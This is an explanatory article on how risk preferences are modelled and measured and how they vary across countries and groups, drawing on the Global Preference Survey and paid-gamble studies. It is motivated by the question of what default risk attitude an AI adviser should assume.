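# How risk preferences differ between people, countries and demographic groups, and what that means for an AI's default

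## What is a risk preference, and how is it measured?

A risk preference is how willing a person is to accept uncertainty about an outcome in exchange for a better average outcome. Someone who keeps their savings in a bank account, although shares pay more on average, gives up some return for a narrower range of results. Someone else with the same savings might buy the shares, and neither is necessarily making a mistake. Economists have studied such differences mainly through choices about money, while psychologists have looked at a wider range of behaviour, from smoking to white-water rafting. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) note in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* that economists usually take risk to mean the variance of monetary outcomes, whereas psychologists and clinicians often mean behaviour that could do harm.

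Risk preferences matter for AI because a large language model (LLM), the kind of system that runs chatbots and AI agents, advises or acts for people in many countries. When a user asks for an investment plan without saying how much risk is acceptable, the model still has to trade risk against reward, and the way it does so is its default risk attitude. A human adviser with an unusual risk attitude misjudges a few dozen clients, but an LLM with a single default makes the same mistake with every user whose preference differs from it.

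### Expected utility and the certainty equivalent

Economists usually model risk preferences with expected utility theory. In this model a person attaches a number, a utility, to each possible outcome, multiplies it by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the results. The person then picks the option with the highest total. For a gamble that pays c₁ with probability p₁ and c₂ with probability p₂, the total is

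EU = p₁u(c₁) + p₂u(c₂).

The shape of u fully determines the person's attitude to risk. If u is a straight line, the person cares only about the average payoff and is risk neutral. If u flattens as c grows, each further unit adds less utility than the one before. Losing 50 then lowers utility by more than gaining 50 raises it, so the person turns down a bet that is fair on average.

Researchers can infer a person's utility, which they can't observe directly, by asking what sure payment the person would swap for a gamble. The certainty equivalent (CE) is the sure amount a person values exactly as much as the gamble. In the model, this means u(CE) = EU, where EU is the gamble's expected utility. A person is risk averse if their certainty equivalent is below the gamble's average payoff.

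To compare people, researchers need a formula for u with one adjustable number in it. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, list constant relative risk aversion among the most common choices:

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ) for γ ≠ 1, and u(c) = ln c for γ = 1.

(They write the coefficient as ρ.) The logarithm is used at γ = 1 because the first formula would divide by zero there. Subtracting the constant 1/(1−γ) from that formula doesn't change any choices, and the result approaches ln c as γ approaches 1. The number γ is the person's relative risk aversion, which determines how fast extra money loses its value. When c doubles, one more unit is worth half as much to a person with γ = 1, a quarter as much at γ = 2, and one thirty-second as much at γ = 5.

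Suppose a gamble gives an even chance of ending up with 150 or 50. At γ = 1 the utility of c is ln c, and the average of ln 150 and ln 50 is the logarithm of √(150 × 50), so the certainty equivalent is about 87. At γ = 2 the utility of c is −1/c, and the average of −1/150 and −1/50 is −1/75, so the certainty equivalent is 75.

| γ | Certainty equivalent | Given up to avoid the risk |
|---|---|---|
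| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | about 87 | about 13 |
| 2 | 75 | 25 |
| 5 | about 59 | about 41 |

If both outcomes are multiplied by a thousand, every certainty equivalent also rises a thousandfold, which is why the aversion is called "relative". *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) pooled 1,021 estimates of γ from 92 studies that infer it from how consumption moves with the returns on savings. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish large estimates, it found a mean of about 1 in economics contexts and 2 to 7 in finance contexts. So every row after the first in the table describes a person whose risk aversion some researchers would consider normal.

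The example assumes that the 150 or 50 is everything the person will have. If someone with γ = 5 already owns 50,000 and the same gamble adds to it, its certainty equivalent is about 99.88, twelve cents below the average. Expected utility theory therefore predicts that nearly everyone is close to risk neutral about small sums, but people plainly are not.

*Modeling Risk Aversion in Economics* (O'Donoghue and Somerville, *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2018) shows how badly estimates of risk aversion from small bets can fail when applied to large ones. Many people with 50,000 dollars would refuse a coin flip to lose 10 dollars or win 12. Under constant relative risk aversion, refusing requires a γ above 831, and anyone with such a γ must also refuse a coin flip to lose 100 dollars or win a trillion. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that other utility curves lead to similar absurdities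 if the person refuses the small bet over a range of wealth levels. A γ estimated from ten-dollar bets is therefore a poor guide to how the same person should handle a pension.

### What prospect theory adds

Prospect theory is the best-known alternative to expected utility theory. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman first published it in 1979, and their *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992) gave it the form that most researchers now use. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they have now, rather than as levels of total wealth.

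The choice of reference point can reverse a decision. Suppose a person can take 10 dollars for certain or flip a coin for 22 dollars or nothing. Someone who compares the outcomes with their present wealth sees no possible loss and may well flip. Someone who already thinks of the 10 dollars as theirs sees a coin flip to lose 10 or win 12 and may refuse, although the payoffs are the same.

That second person probably refuses because of loss aversion, which means that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman estimated from their experiments that losses weigh about 2.25 times as much as gains. Loss aversion also resolves the trillion-dollar problem. In the simplest version of the model, a person with this ratio turns down the flip to lose 10 or win 12, because the gain is only 1.2 times the loss, but accepts a flip to lose 100 or win 9,000.

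The remaining piece is likelihood dependence, meaning that people's willingness to take a risk changes with the probabilities involved. People act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. With the 1992 formula and parameter values for gains, a 5% chance gets a weight of about 13% and a 95% chance a weight of about 79%. A 5% chance of 100 then has a certainty equivalent of about 10, twice its average payoff, while a 95% chance of 100 has one of about 77, below its average of 95. So the same person seeks risk when a gain is unlikely and avoids it when a gain is likely. The pattern reverses for losses, where people will pay more than the average loss to remove a small chance of disaster but will gamble to avoid a loss that is nearly certain. In the model, the same household can therefore consistently buy both a lottery ticket and fire insurance.

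It also means that "more risk averse" can be an incomplete description. One group may be more cautious than another about likely gains but less cautious about long shots, and a single γ would average out these differences.

### Three ways to measure it

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorted 358 measures of risk preference from long-running surveys into three categories. Measures from different categories agree only weakly with one another, so it matters which category a study used.

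A propensity measure is a self-rating. A typical question is "Are you generally a risk-taking person or do you try to avoid risks?", with answers on a scale. Other versions are limited to one area of life, such as health, driving or work. The question takes seconds to answer, and people can draw on years of memories about themselves. But each respondent decides what counts as a risk and whom to compare themselves with. In *Risk Preference*, Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018) concede that they cannot tell how far age differences in self-ratings reflect a change in comparison group. Similarly, if people in a cautious country rate themselves against one another, self-ratings will make countries look more alike than they are. Many economists simply distrust answers given with nothing at stake.

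A frequency measure is a report of how often someone does risky things, such as an answer to "How many cigarettes do you smoke per day?" It covers specific acts that an observer could in principle check, usually over a set period. But the answers also depend on opportunity. A person without a car has no record of reckless driving, whatever their temperament. Addiction affects the answers too, because a heavy smoker's twentieth cigarette of the day may have little to do with any appetite for risk. In comparisons between countries, prices and laws also matter. For example, the number of drinks people have per week partly reflects the tax on alcohol.

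A behavioural measure is a score computed from choices in a set task, such as choosing between an even chance of 20 euros or nothing and 8 euros for certain. In *All over the map*, l'Haridon and Vieider (2019) gave 2,939 students in 30 countries lists of such choices. Within a list, the lottery stays the same and the sure amount changes. Someone who prefers the lottery to 8 euros but prefers 9 euros to the lottery values it at about 8.50 euros, which is called their certainty equivalent. The lottery's average payoff is 10 euros. The researchers paid the students according to their choices and adjusted the amounts for each country's price level.

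In behavioural tasks, everyone faces the same options with the same stated odds, so differences in opportunity don't affect the results. But the tasks require arithmetic, and some also require learning and memory, so a score can reflect numeracy as much as risk preference. The tasks also cover few areas of life. In the collection that Bagaïni and colleagues assembled, propensity measures covered nine areas, while behavioural measures covered only four, all related to money.

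Random errors in these lists need not cancel out, so they can bias the results. A student who switches to the sure amount at a random point between 0 and 20 euros will have an average certainty equivalent of 10 euros, whatever the lottery is. They will look very risk-seeking when offered a one-in-eight chance of 20 euros, which pays 2.50 on average, and risk-averse when offered a seven-in-eight chance, which pays 17.50 on average. Carelessness alone can therefore produce the same pattern as likelihood dependence. This may partly explain why l'Haridon and Vieider found that cognitive ability was related mostly to likelihood dependence, and much less to people's overall willingness to take risks.

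### Preferences and beliefs

A risk preference differs from a belief about how likely harm is, but it is often impossible to tell them apart from behaviour alone. Suppose a homeowner has a 5% chance of losing 10,000 dollars and pays 600 dollars for full insurance. The average loss is 500 dollars, so the homeowner may be risk-averse. They may also be risk-neutral but believe the chance is 7%, which would make the average loss 700 dollars.

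The distinction affects forecasts of how people will respond to a new rule. For an insurance market with these numbers, Barseghyan and colleagues explain the same sales in two ways. In one, households weigh the loss at its true 5% probability and dislike risk a good deal. In the other, they act as if the probability were 10% and dislike risk less. Both explanations fit the observed demand for full insurance exactly, but if a regulator requires every policy to carry a 2,500-dollar deductible, the second predicts fewer buyers than the first.

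They also differ on what would help the household. If the 10% is an error, telling people the true figure may change what they want to buy, but if they know the odds and still want the cover, there is no error to correct. An adviser who assumes all cautious clients are misinformed will override real preferences, while assuming none are will leave mistakes in place.

Lottery tasks largely avoid this confusion because the experimenter states the odds, but self-ratings and habits don't. For example, a man who smokes because he thinks cigarettes are harmless is not accepting a risk in the sense that γ describes.

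### Standard deviation units and shares of variance

Answers on a survey scale have no natural unit, so researchers express them in standard deviations (SD). They subtract the sample average from each score and divide by the standard deviation. In a worldwide survey, such as the Global Preference Survey (GPS) of 2012, 0 is the world average and 1 SD is a typical person's distance from it. A group that averages +0.2 is a fifth of that distance above the world average.

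Variance, the square of the standard deviation (SD), splits exactly into two parts: the variance of group averages around the overall average, and the variance of individuals around their own group's average. When the groups are countries, the between-country share is the first part divided by the total. If country averages typically lie 0.3 SD from the world average, that share is 0.3², or 9%, and the other 91% of the variation is between people in the same country.

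Because variance is measured in squared units, a modest gap between groups can look tiny when expressed as a share of variance. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves with the same spread. If their averages differ by 0.2 SD, group membership accounts for 1% of the variance, and a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower one 56% of the time. If the averages differ by a full SD, these figures are 25% and 79%, so guessing which of two people from different groups is bolder based on group alone would still be wrong about one time in five.

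Random error makes differences between groups look like a smaller share of the variation than they are. The error almost disappears in an average over a thousand people, but it stays in each person's score, so it counts as variation within groups. If 40% of the variance in a measure is noise and 10% of the variance in raw scores is between countries, then differences between countries make up about 17% of the real variance.

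The share of variance explained also depends on which differences are being explained. l'Haridon and Vieider could explain a large part of the differences between country averages with a few economic indicators, but the characteristics they recorded for each student explained little of the differences between individuals. These findings are compatible because explaining country averages accounts for only the between-country part of the variance.

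## How much do people differ, and how much of it lies between countries?

The main source on how risk preferences vary around the world is the Global Preference Survey (GPS), which measured risk taking and five other preferences in 2012. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reported its results for about 80,000 people in 76 countries. Average risk taking differed clearly between countries, but these differences made up only 9.0% of the total variation. The other 91% was between people in the same country.

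### Whom Gallup interviewed

Earlier international comparisons had mostly used students or other groups that were easy to recruit. Falk and colleagues added their questions to the World Poll, an annual survey by the polling company Gallup, which draws random samples of residents aged 15 and over. The 76 countries contain about 90% of the world's population. The median sample per country was 1,000 people, with about 2,500 each in China, India and Iran and 504 each in Haiti and Suriname.

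In most countries, Gallup's interviewers went door to door. Gallup picked clusters of households, sent the interviewer along a random route, and then chose one member of each household at random, for example whoever had the most recent birthday. In 18 countries, most of them rich, it interviewed people by telephone. Gallup weighted the answers so that each sample matched its country's population by gender and age.

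Some samples left out a lot of people. Falk and colleagues report in their appendix that Gallup interviewed only citizens and Arab expatriates in the United Arab Emirates, which excluded more than half of the adults. The same rule excluded about a fifth of the adults in Saudi Arabia.

### How the researchers chose the questions

Gallup could spare seven or eight minutes per interview for all six preferences. Experiments with real money take longer, and paying 80,000 people would have been very expensive, so the researchers looked for short questions that could replace experiments. *The Preference Survey Module* (2016) describes the procedure. A group of 409 German undergraduates made paid choices in a laboratory and also answered a long list of possible survey questions. For each preference, the researchers kept the questions that together best predicted the paid choices. For risk, these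 were a series of hypothetical choices and a self-rating.

Gallup then tested the questions on 10 to 15 people in each of 22 countries. The word "lottery" troubled some Muslim participants, so the final version uses "draw" instead.

The hypothetical choices follow what researchers call a staircase procedure. In the German version, everyone first chose between 160 euros for certain and an even chance of 300 euros or nothing. The draw stayed the same in all five questions, but the sure amount depended on the previous answer. It fell to 80 euros for people who had taken the sure money and rose to 240 for people who had taken the draw. Later changes were of 40, 20 and 10 euros. One person's answers might run like this:

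| Question | Sure amount | Choice | Certainty equivalent must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | sure amount | below 160 |
| 2 | 80 | draw | above 80 |
| 3 | 120 | sure amount | below 120 |
| 4 | 100 | draw | above 100 |
| 5 | 110 | sure amount | below 110 |

This person values the draw at between 100 and 110 euros, which is less than its average payoff of 150, so they are risk averse. Five questions can separate 32 levels of risk taking this way, whereas a full list of choices would need 31 rows. However, later answers can't correct an early mistake. If someone values the draw at 200 euros but takes the 160 by mistake, their recorded value can't be above 160.

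For the self-rating, respondents said how willing they were to take risks in general, from 0 ("completely unwilling") to 10 ("very willing").

The researchers converted both answers to standard deviation (SD) units, added them with weights of 0.473 for the staircase result and 0.527 for the self-rating, and converted the total to SD units too. The weights reflect how well each answer predicted the German students' paid choices. Since more than half of the score comes from a self-rating, the score can't be converted into a value of γ. Someone who scores +0.3 is more willing than average to take risks, but the score doesn't measure how much money they would give up to avoid a risk.

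### Why the stakes differed from country to country

The researchers set the amounts in each country at the same share of median household income as in Germany. A prize of 300 euros in Germany became about 1,200 rupees in Pakistan, or roughly 10 euros at the time. If people become more cautious as stakes grow, a fixed prize would have made people in poor countries look more risk averse simply because it was larger relative to their incomes. The researchers also rounded the amounts so that the arithmetic would be about equally easy everywhere.

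The fieldwork did not always follow this plan. In Iran, interviewers offered all 2,507 respondents amounts ten times too large. For 132 people in Uganda who took the survey in Runyankole, only the prize in the draw was ten times too large, which made the draw look far more attractive than it should have. The researchers could not repair either error. In five other countries, mistakes affected single steps of the staircase, so the researchers assigned people the midpoint of the levels that their earlier answers still allowed.

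### Where people take more risks

Falk and colleagues report these regional averages:

| Region | Countries | Average risk taking (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11 | +0.34 |
| North Africa and the Middle East | 9 | +0.16 |
| United States, Canada and Australia | 3 | +0.15 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 13 | −0.03 |
| South and East Asia | 13 | −0.10 |
| Western Europe | 11 | −0.11 |
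| Eastern Europe | 16 | −0.12 |

The ten most risk-tolerant countries are all in Africa or the Middle East, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa. China, Japan and South Korea are relatively cautious. Americans, Canadians and Australians score about as high on average as people in the Middle East, and Western Europeans score about as low as Eastern Europeans, so risk tolerance doesn't divide neatly between rich and poor countries or between West and East.

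The 76 countries form 2,850 pairs, and average scores differ significantly at the 1% level in 78% of them. Chance alone would produce significant differences in about 1%, so the differences are not sampling accidents. But with a thousand people per country, a gap of roughly 0.12 SD is enough to be significant, and we can infer very little about any two individuals from a gap that small.

Even the largest regional gap, 0.46 SD between sub-Saharan Africa and Eastern Europe, leaves much overlap. If scores in both regions follow bell curves with a spread of about 1 SD, a random person from sub-Saharan Africa scores higher than a random Eastern European about 63% of the time.

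### The between-country share

Falk and colleagues predicted each person's score from their country alone and found that 9.0% of the variance in risk taking lies between countries. The share for the other preferences ranges from 7.0% for willingness to punish unfair treatment to 13.5% for patience, so risk taking is not unusual.

Differences between countries account for 9.0% of the variance in scores, so individuals typically lie about 0.95 SD from their own country's average, compared with 1 SD from the average of the whole sample. Two random people from the same country are therefore almost as far apart as two from anywhere in the sample, and knowing a stranger's country makes a guess at their score only slightly more accurate.

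Adding gender, age and self-rated maths skill to country raises the share of variation in risk taking that can be explained only slightly, to about 17%. Using a person's region within the country instead of the country raises it to 22%. Most of the variation is therefore between people who are similar on these measures, although part of it is error.

The 9.0% describes a set of countries rather than humanity as a whole. Gallup interviewed about as many people in Estonia as in Indonesia, so the two count about equally, and China and India together make up only about 6% of the sample. If the sample were weighted by population, they would make up more than a third, and the between-country share could be higher or lower.

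### Correcting for measurement error

Some of the variation within countries is not a difference between people at all. The same person may give a 6 on the self-rating today and a 4 next week, or misread one of the five choices. Write M for the recorded score, P for the person's true preference and e for a random error, so that M = P + e. If the error is unrelated to the preference, then

Var(M) = Var(P) + Var(e).

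The 9.0% is the variance of the country averages divided by Var(M), but we want that variance divided by Var(P). Random error inflates Var(M) but nearly cancels in the country averages, so removing it raises the between-country share.

The size of the correction depends on how noisy the answers are, which researchers can estimate by asking the same people the same question twice. If true preferences have not changed in the meantime and the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the correlation between the two sets of answers equals Var(P)/Var(M). Dividing 9.0% by this test-retest correlation gives the corrected share. (In a footnote, Falk and colleagues word the rule the wrong way round, as a division by the share of variance that is error, but their numbers follow the correct formula.)

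| Test-retest correlation | Between-country share | Typical error of a guess from country alone, in true SDs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no error) | 9% | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 15% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 0.91 |
| 0.33 | 27% | 0.85 |
| 0.18 | 50% | 0.71 |

Falk and colleagues report that test-retest correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 are typical for single questions like theirs, and they offer 0.33 as a very conservative case. The 15% row is preferable to the 27% row for two reasons. The GPS score combines two answers whose errors partly cancel, so it should be more reliable than either answer alone. Some people also change between interviews, which lowers the test-retest correlation but isn't error. Half of the true variation would lie between countries only if noise made up about 82% of the variance in the recorded scores, roughly twice what the retest studies suggest.

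This correction only accounts for errors that average out within a country. An error that most people in a country share, such as a habit of avoiding the ends of a scale, shifts the country's average, and asking everyone again would not reveal it.

### Do the questions work outside Germany?

The survey questions used to measure risk preferences worldwide were selected by testing them on German students. Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*, repeated the German procedure with 1,932 students in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States. The students made paid choices between sure amounts and an even chance of a prize, and answered the survey questions about risk in a separate session a week earlier or later.

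The staircase predicted paid choices in all five countries, and in each the strength of the relationship was compatible with the German result. This is largely unsurprising, since the staircase is the same task without the money, but it does address the common worry that GPS respondents had nothing at stake. Their hypothetical choices probably resemble what they would have done for pay, at least if they are like these students.

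The self-rating did worse, with a correlation of 0.23 with paid risk taking when the researchers pooled the countries. Colombia was the only new country where the relationship was compatible in strength with the German one. When Kosfeld and colleagues reran the search for the best pair of questions in each new country, the pair always included a set of hypothetical choices and never included the general self-rating. Adding any self-rating to the hypothetical choices barely improved the predictions. The self-rating nevertheless has the larger weight in the GPS score.

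This would be a serious flaw if paid choices were the right standard, but Kosfeld and colleagues doubt that they are. In their data, hypothetical and paid choices formed one cluster and most self-ratings formed others, which suggests that choices and self-ratings capture different aspects of risk preference. Self-ratings also tracked individual differences in behaviors such as smoking and financial investment better than choices did. The GPS score is then best understood as an average of two related but distinct things, and a country could rank high on one but not the other.

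Kosfeld and colleagues generally found the weakest results in Kenya across the preferences they studied. They also summarise a smaller study of low-income Kenyan households, in which hypothetical choices predicted paid ones but self-ratings did poorly. Kenya is the only country in sub-Saharan Africa where either study tested the questions, and that region has the highest GPS scores. The +0.34 for sub-Saharan Africa therefore deserves less confidence than the −0.11 for Western Europe.

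### What the scores predict

If the scores measure willingness to take risks, people with higher scores should take more risks in life. Falk and colleagues checked this by comparing people within the same country. Those who scored 1 SD higher were about 2.7 percentage points more likely to be self-employed, or 2.4 points after adjustment for region, age, gender, income, maths skill and religion. Among people without a business, those who scored 1 SD higher were about 2 points more likely to be planning to start one.

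They also smoked a little more. On a smoking scale of 0 (never), 1 (occasionally) and 2 (frequently), people whose score was 1 SD higher averaged 0.057 more, or 0.032 more after the same adjustments. The adjusted difference is equivalent to about three in every hundred people moving up one step, for example from never smoking to smoking occasionally.

These effects are small, as expected when a few questions are used to predict behaviour that also depends on money, family and local custom. They also do not show the direction of causation, because years of running a business may lead someone to describe themselves as a risk-taker. They are useful because they point in the same direction in most countries, which would not have happened if people outside Europe had simply misunderstood the questions.

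Country averages predict outcomes less well. Countries with higher average risk taking did not file more patents per person. Higher average risk taking was associated with more scientific articles and higher productivity only after the researchers adjusted for geography and climate, and neither relationship remained once they also accounted for patience.

### Are the country averages comparable?

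All the evidence from self-employment, smoking and paid experiments compares people in the same country. It suggests that a German who answers 7 is usually bolder than a German who answers 4, and likewise for two Ghanaians. But the map requires that a German and a Ghanaian who both answer 7 be equally bold, which this evidence doesn't show.

If people judge themselves against their neighbours, the 9.0% is too low. Cultures may also differ in how readily people use high numbers or how much they admire risk-taking. This could create differences between countries that are unrelated to how people act, and so make the 9.0% too high. Falk and colleagues' translators translated each question into the local language and back to keep the wording equivalent, but careful translation can't remove either problem.

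The staircase avoids these biases, since an even chance of a prize is the same thing everywhere, but it depends on people understanding the choice. According to Falk and colleagues' notes on fieldwork errors, 118 of 1,000 respondents in Vietnam took the draw even when the sure amount was as large as the prize. An ordinary taste for risk doesn't explain swapping a certain 600,000 dong for a coin flip that pays 600,000 or nothing. These respondents may have misunderstood the question or given the same answer each time, but they received scores at the very top of the scale.

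Confusion of this kind could distort the comparison between countries. Someone who answers all five questions at random will on average appear to value the draw at about 160 euros, slightly above its average payoff. In a country where most people are risk averse, more confused respondents would therefore make the population look more willing to take risks. But in almost every country, people who rated themselves worse at maths had lower risk-taking scores, whereas confusion should have raised them. This counts against confusion as an explanation for the high scores in Africa.

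The staircase also covers only an even chance of a gain, so it can't detect likelihood dependence. It omits losses, which usually worry an adviser's clients most.

Finally, the interviews are now 14 years old. *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences* (Becker, Borner and colleagues, 2026) compares the GPS with other international datasets. According to *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a research blog's summary of the paper, countries rank much the same from one representative survey to another, so the map is unlikely to be an accident of one year's fieldwork. This agreement is weaker evidence against cultural differences in how people rate themselves, because surveys that all rely on self-ratings could share the same bias.

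## Do other international studies find the same pattern?

They do in part. Studies that use paid gambles or different survey questions also find high risk tolerance in several poor countries, especially in Africa, and caution in Germany and Japan. Their results differ from those of the Global Preference Survey (GPS) for the United States and parts of Latin America, and from one another for China.

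### Paid gambles in 30 countries

l'Haridon and Vieider ran their experiment between September 2011 and October 2012, at almost the same time as the GPS fieldwork. The two studies have little else in common. Instead of a short survey of the general population, l'Haridon and Vieider had about 100 students per country spend an hour on paid choices. They used 28 gambles: 14 with only gains, 13 with only losses, and one that could go either way. In the loss part, students first received an amount equal to the largest possible loss, so nobody could leave out of pocket.

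With so many gambles, the researchers could fit a version of prospect theory. They treated the value of money as a straight line on each side of zero, which is reasonable for stakes of 20 euros. A person's attitude to a gain then depends only on the weight they give to its probability p:

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α)

If α and β are both 1, the weight equals the probability. α measures sensitivity to the odds, and the further it falls below 1, the stronger the likelihood dependence. A higher β lowers the weight of a gain at any odds, so the researchers call it pessimism. A third parameter, λ, measures loss aversion.

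In every country, sensitivity to the odds of a gain was below 0.9 and students were loss averse. In the pooled data, a loss weighed 1.94 times as much as an equal gain. Students in Germany, Australia and the United States were the most pessimistic about gains, followed by those in countries such as Spain, Belgium, Japan and India. Students in Ethiopia, Nicaragua, Nigeria and Peru were the least pessimistic. In between were Brazil, Malaysia, Tunisia and, unlike other Western countries, the United Kingdom. Vieider, Lefebvre and colleagues (2015), who analysed the same experiment in *Common components of risk and uncertainty attitudes across contexts and domains*, point out that most of the British students had parents from Pakistan or India.

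People in poorer countries were less pessimistic about gains, but they also had lower sensitivity and higher loss aversion. The table uses l'Haridon and Vieider's estimates for national income to compare what the formula predicts for male students in the United States and male students in a country as poor as Ethiopia. Each gamble pays 20 euros or nothing.

| Chance of winning | Average payoff | Certainty equivalent, United States | Certainty equivalent, country as poor as Ethiopia |
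|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| 1 in 2 | 10 | 9.4 | 10.7 |
| 7 in 8 | 17.5 | 16.2 | 15.6 |

Students in the poorer country value the long shot almost twice as highly and take slightly more risk on the coin flip, but they are a little more cautious about the likely gain. Carelessness could explain some of this, since answers were noisier in poorer countries, but random answers can't raise the value of the coin flip above 10.

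The difference also disappears when a gamble can lose money. By the same estimates, a student in either country would risk losing about 11 euros on a coin flip that could win 20, because higher loss aversion in the poorer country offsets the lower pessimism there. This result is less certain than those in the table, because only one gamble in the experiment mixed gains with losses. It still matters for financial advice, since most investments can lose money.

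Students are an unusual group, and in a poor country they may come from unusually rich families. l'Haridon and Vieider therefore compared their results with an experiment that used the same type of task in a representative sample of rural Ethiopians. The villagers' risk attitudes were similar to those of the Ethiopian students, and the villagers were more risk tolerant than the Western students, so family wealth doesn't explain the Ethiopian students' risk tolerance.

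### How much of the variation lies between countries

The paid choices also support the GPS finding that most of the variation is within countries. Differences between countries made up 13.3% of the variance in pessimism about gains and 6.4% of the variance in the corresponding parameter for losses. L'Haridon and Vieider estimated random error separately, so the 13.3% should be compared with the GPS share after correction for noise, about 15%, rather than the raw 9.0%. The two figures are close partly by luck, because the paid choices came from students, who resemble one another more than the general population does, and this raises the between-country share.

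The share was over 30% for sensitivity to the odds and for loss aversion. Countries therefore differ more in how people respond to probabilities and losses than in how willing they generally are to take risks for gains, and a single score for risk taking would miss much of this variation.

Adding each student's gender, age, height, grades and subject of study to the model hardly raised the share of variance it explained. A few facts about the country, mainly income per person, income inequality and membership of the oil cartel OPEC, explained more than half of the differences in pessimism between countries, but only about 7% of all the variation between students.

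### Do survey answers track paid choices?

The students also rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, both in general and in areas such as finance, so Vieider and colleagues could compare these ratings with the choices the students made when money was at stake.

Within countries, the general self-rating correlated weakly with paid choices about gains. The correlation was in the expected direction in 27 of 30 countries and significant in 19, compared with the one or two significant results expected by chance. It averaged 0.18, ranging from about zero in the United States and Tunisia to nearly 0.4 in Japan and Malaysia. For losses, the average was 0.09. Low agreement between measures in the same person is common in this field, and it doesn't show whether country averages agree.

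The country averages did agree better on one of the two questions:

| Self-rating | Average correlation within countries | Correlation between country averages |
|---|---|---|
| General | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Financial | 0.17 | 0.48 |

*(All correlations are with paid choices about gains at known odds.)*

With only 30 countries, these figures are imprecise. The true value for the 0.48 could plausibly lie between about 0.14 and 0.72, and the 0.26 is not significantly different from zero. Vieider and colleagues conclude that surveys can be used to compare countries. That seems fair for the financial question but optimistic for the general one, the kind the GPS used.

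An unusually large number of students in their data chose the top of the scale, "fully prepared to take risks", and most of them came from a handful of countries, above all Nicaragua and Nigeria. Students in those countries also took a lot of risk when real money was at stake, so their high ratings apparently reflected more than a cultural habit of choosing high numbers.

### Hypothetical gambles in 53 countries

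In the INTRA survey, reported in 2015, Rieger, Wang and Hens asked economics students in 53 countries how much they would pay for various lotteries and how much they would pay to avoid losses. The survey covered more countries than the paid experiment but used no real money. As in that experiment, students in richer countries were on average more risk averse.

L'Haridon and Vieider, whose own dataset is a rival to INTRA, point out that the prices are hard to interpret. Someone who buys a lottery ticket can end up worse off than before, so the price they offer reflects loss aversion as well as their attitude to the gain. For example, someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains but is otherwise risk neutral would accept a sure 10 euros in place of a coin flip that pays 20 euros or nothing. But they would pay only about 6.70 euros for a ticket to the same flip, because at that price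 the possible gain is about 13.30 euros, twice the possible loss.

This problem should make poorer countries look more cautious in INTRA than in the paid experiment, because their students were more loss averse. The relationship with national income still has the same direction in both, so their agreement is a little more convincing than if the bias ran the other way.

The two studies disagree about whether culture explains the differences between countries. Rieger, Wang and Hens attributed the differences they found mostly to uncertainty avoidance, a cultural scale developed by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. l'Haridon and Vieider chose some of their countries because they differed on Hofstede's scales, but found that the scales explained almost nothing.

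### The World Values Survey and Hofstede's scale

GPS risk taking correlates only modestly with two older, widely used country measures. Across countries, its correlation is 0.32 with a question in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs and values, and −0.38 with Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance. Both correlations are in the expected direction. The GPS and the World Values Survey question would rank two randomly chosen countries in the same order about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

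Small samples can't be the main reason. With 1,000 people per country, sampling error in a GPS average is roughly 0.03 standard deviations (SD), while country averages typically lie about 0.3 SD from the world average. Even if the sampling error were twice as large, it would hardly weaken a correlation. The measures must capture different things, or people in different countries must answer them differently.

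The World Values Survey asks respondents how much they are like a person to whom adventure, taking risks and an exciting life are important. This is a question about values. A farmer who stakes the year's income on a new crop may have no wish for adventure, and a keen paraglider may keep all their savings in the bank. A country could easily have more people like the farmer than like the paraglider, or the reverse.

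Hofstede's scale is further removed from risk preference. He built it from a survey of IBM employees around 1970, using questions about whether company rules should ever be broken, how long people expected to stay with the firm and how often they felt nervous at work. Hofstede warned against equating uncertainty avoidance with risk avoidance, since people who dislike ambiguity may accept a familiar risk. His survey also predates the GPS by four decades. Given these differences, the correlation of −0.38 is perhaps stronger than one should expect.

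### China

China's ranking on willingness to take risks can depend heavily on the study. In 1998, Weber and Hsee asked people in four countries to value hypothetical gambles with even odds, and found that Chinese respondents were less risk averse than Americans and Germans. *Risk Preferences in China* (Haering and Heinrich, 2017) reviewed the later evidence. In unpaid surveys, the Chinese were again more willing to take risks than Germans and Americans, but experiments with real money gave less clear results.

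In l'Haridon and Vieider's experiment, the 204 Chinese students were only slightly less pessimistic about gains than the 97 Americans. Their responses to the odds of losses also followed the same general pattern. The GPS, although unpaid, found the Chinese more cautious than Americans, the opposite of what the older surveys found.

| Evidence | Chinese compared with Americans |
|---|---|
| Weber and Hsee, hypothetical gambles | more willing to take risks |
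| l'Haridon and Vieider, paid gambles | slightly more willing |
| GPS, hypothetical choices and self-rating | less willing |

Payment alone can't explain this, because the two unpaid studies are at opposite ends of the range. The lack of real money in the GPS probably isn't the cause either, since Kosfeld and colleagues found that hypothetical choices predicted paid ones among Chinese students. However, that finding doesn't rule out a bias shared by all Chinese respondents.

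The difference in samples is a more likely explanation. Gallup interviewed Chinese people of all ages, whereas the experiments mostly used students at urban universities. If young, educated Chinese people are much more willing to take risks than other Chinese people, and the same gap is smaller in the United States, both results could be right about the people they cover. None of these studies tests that directly.

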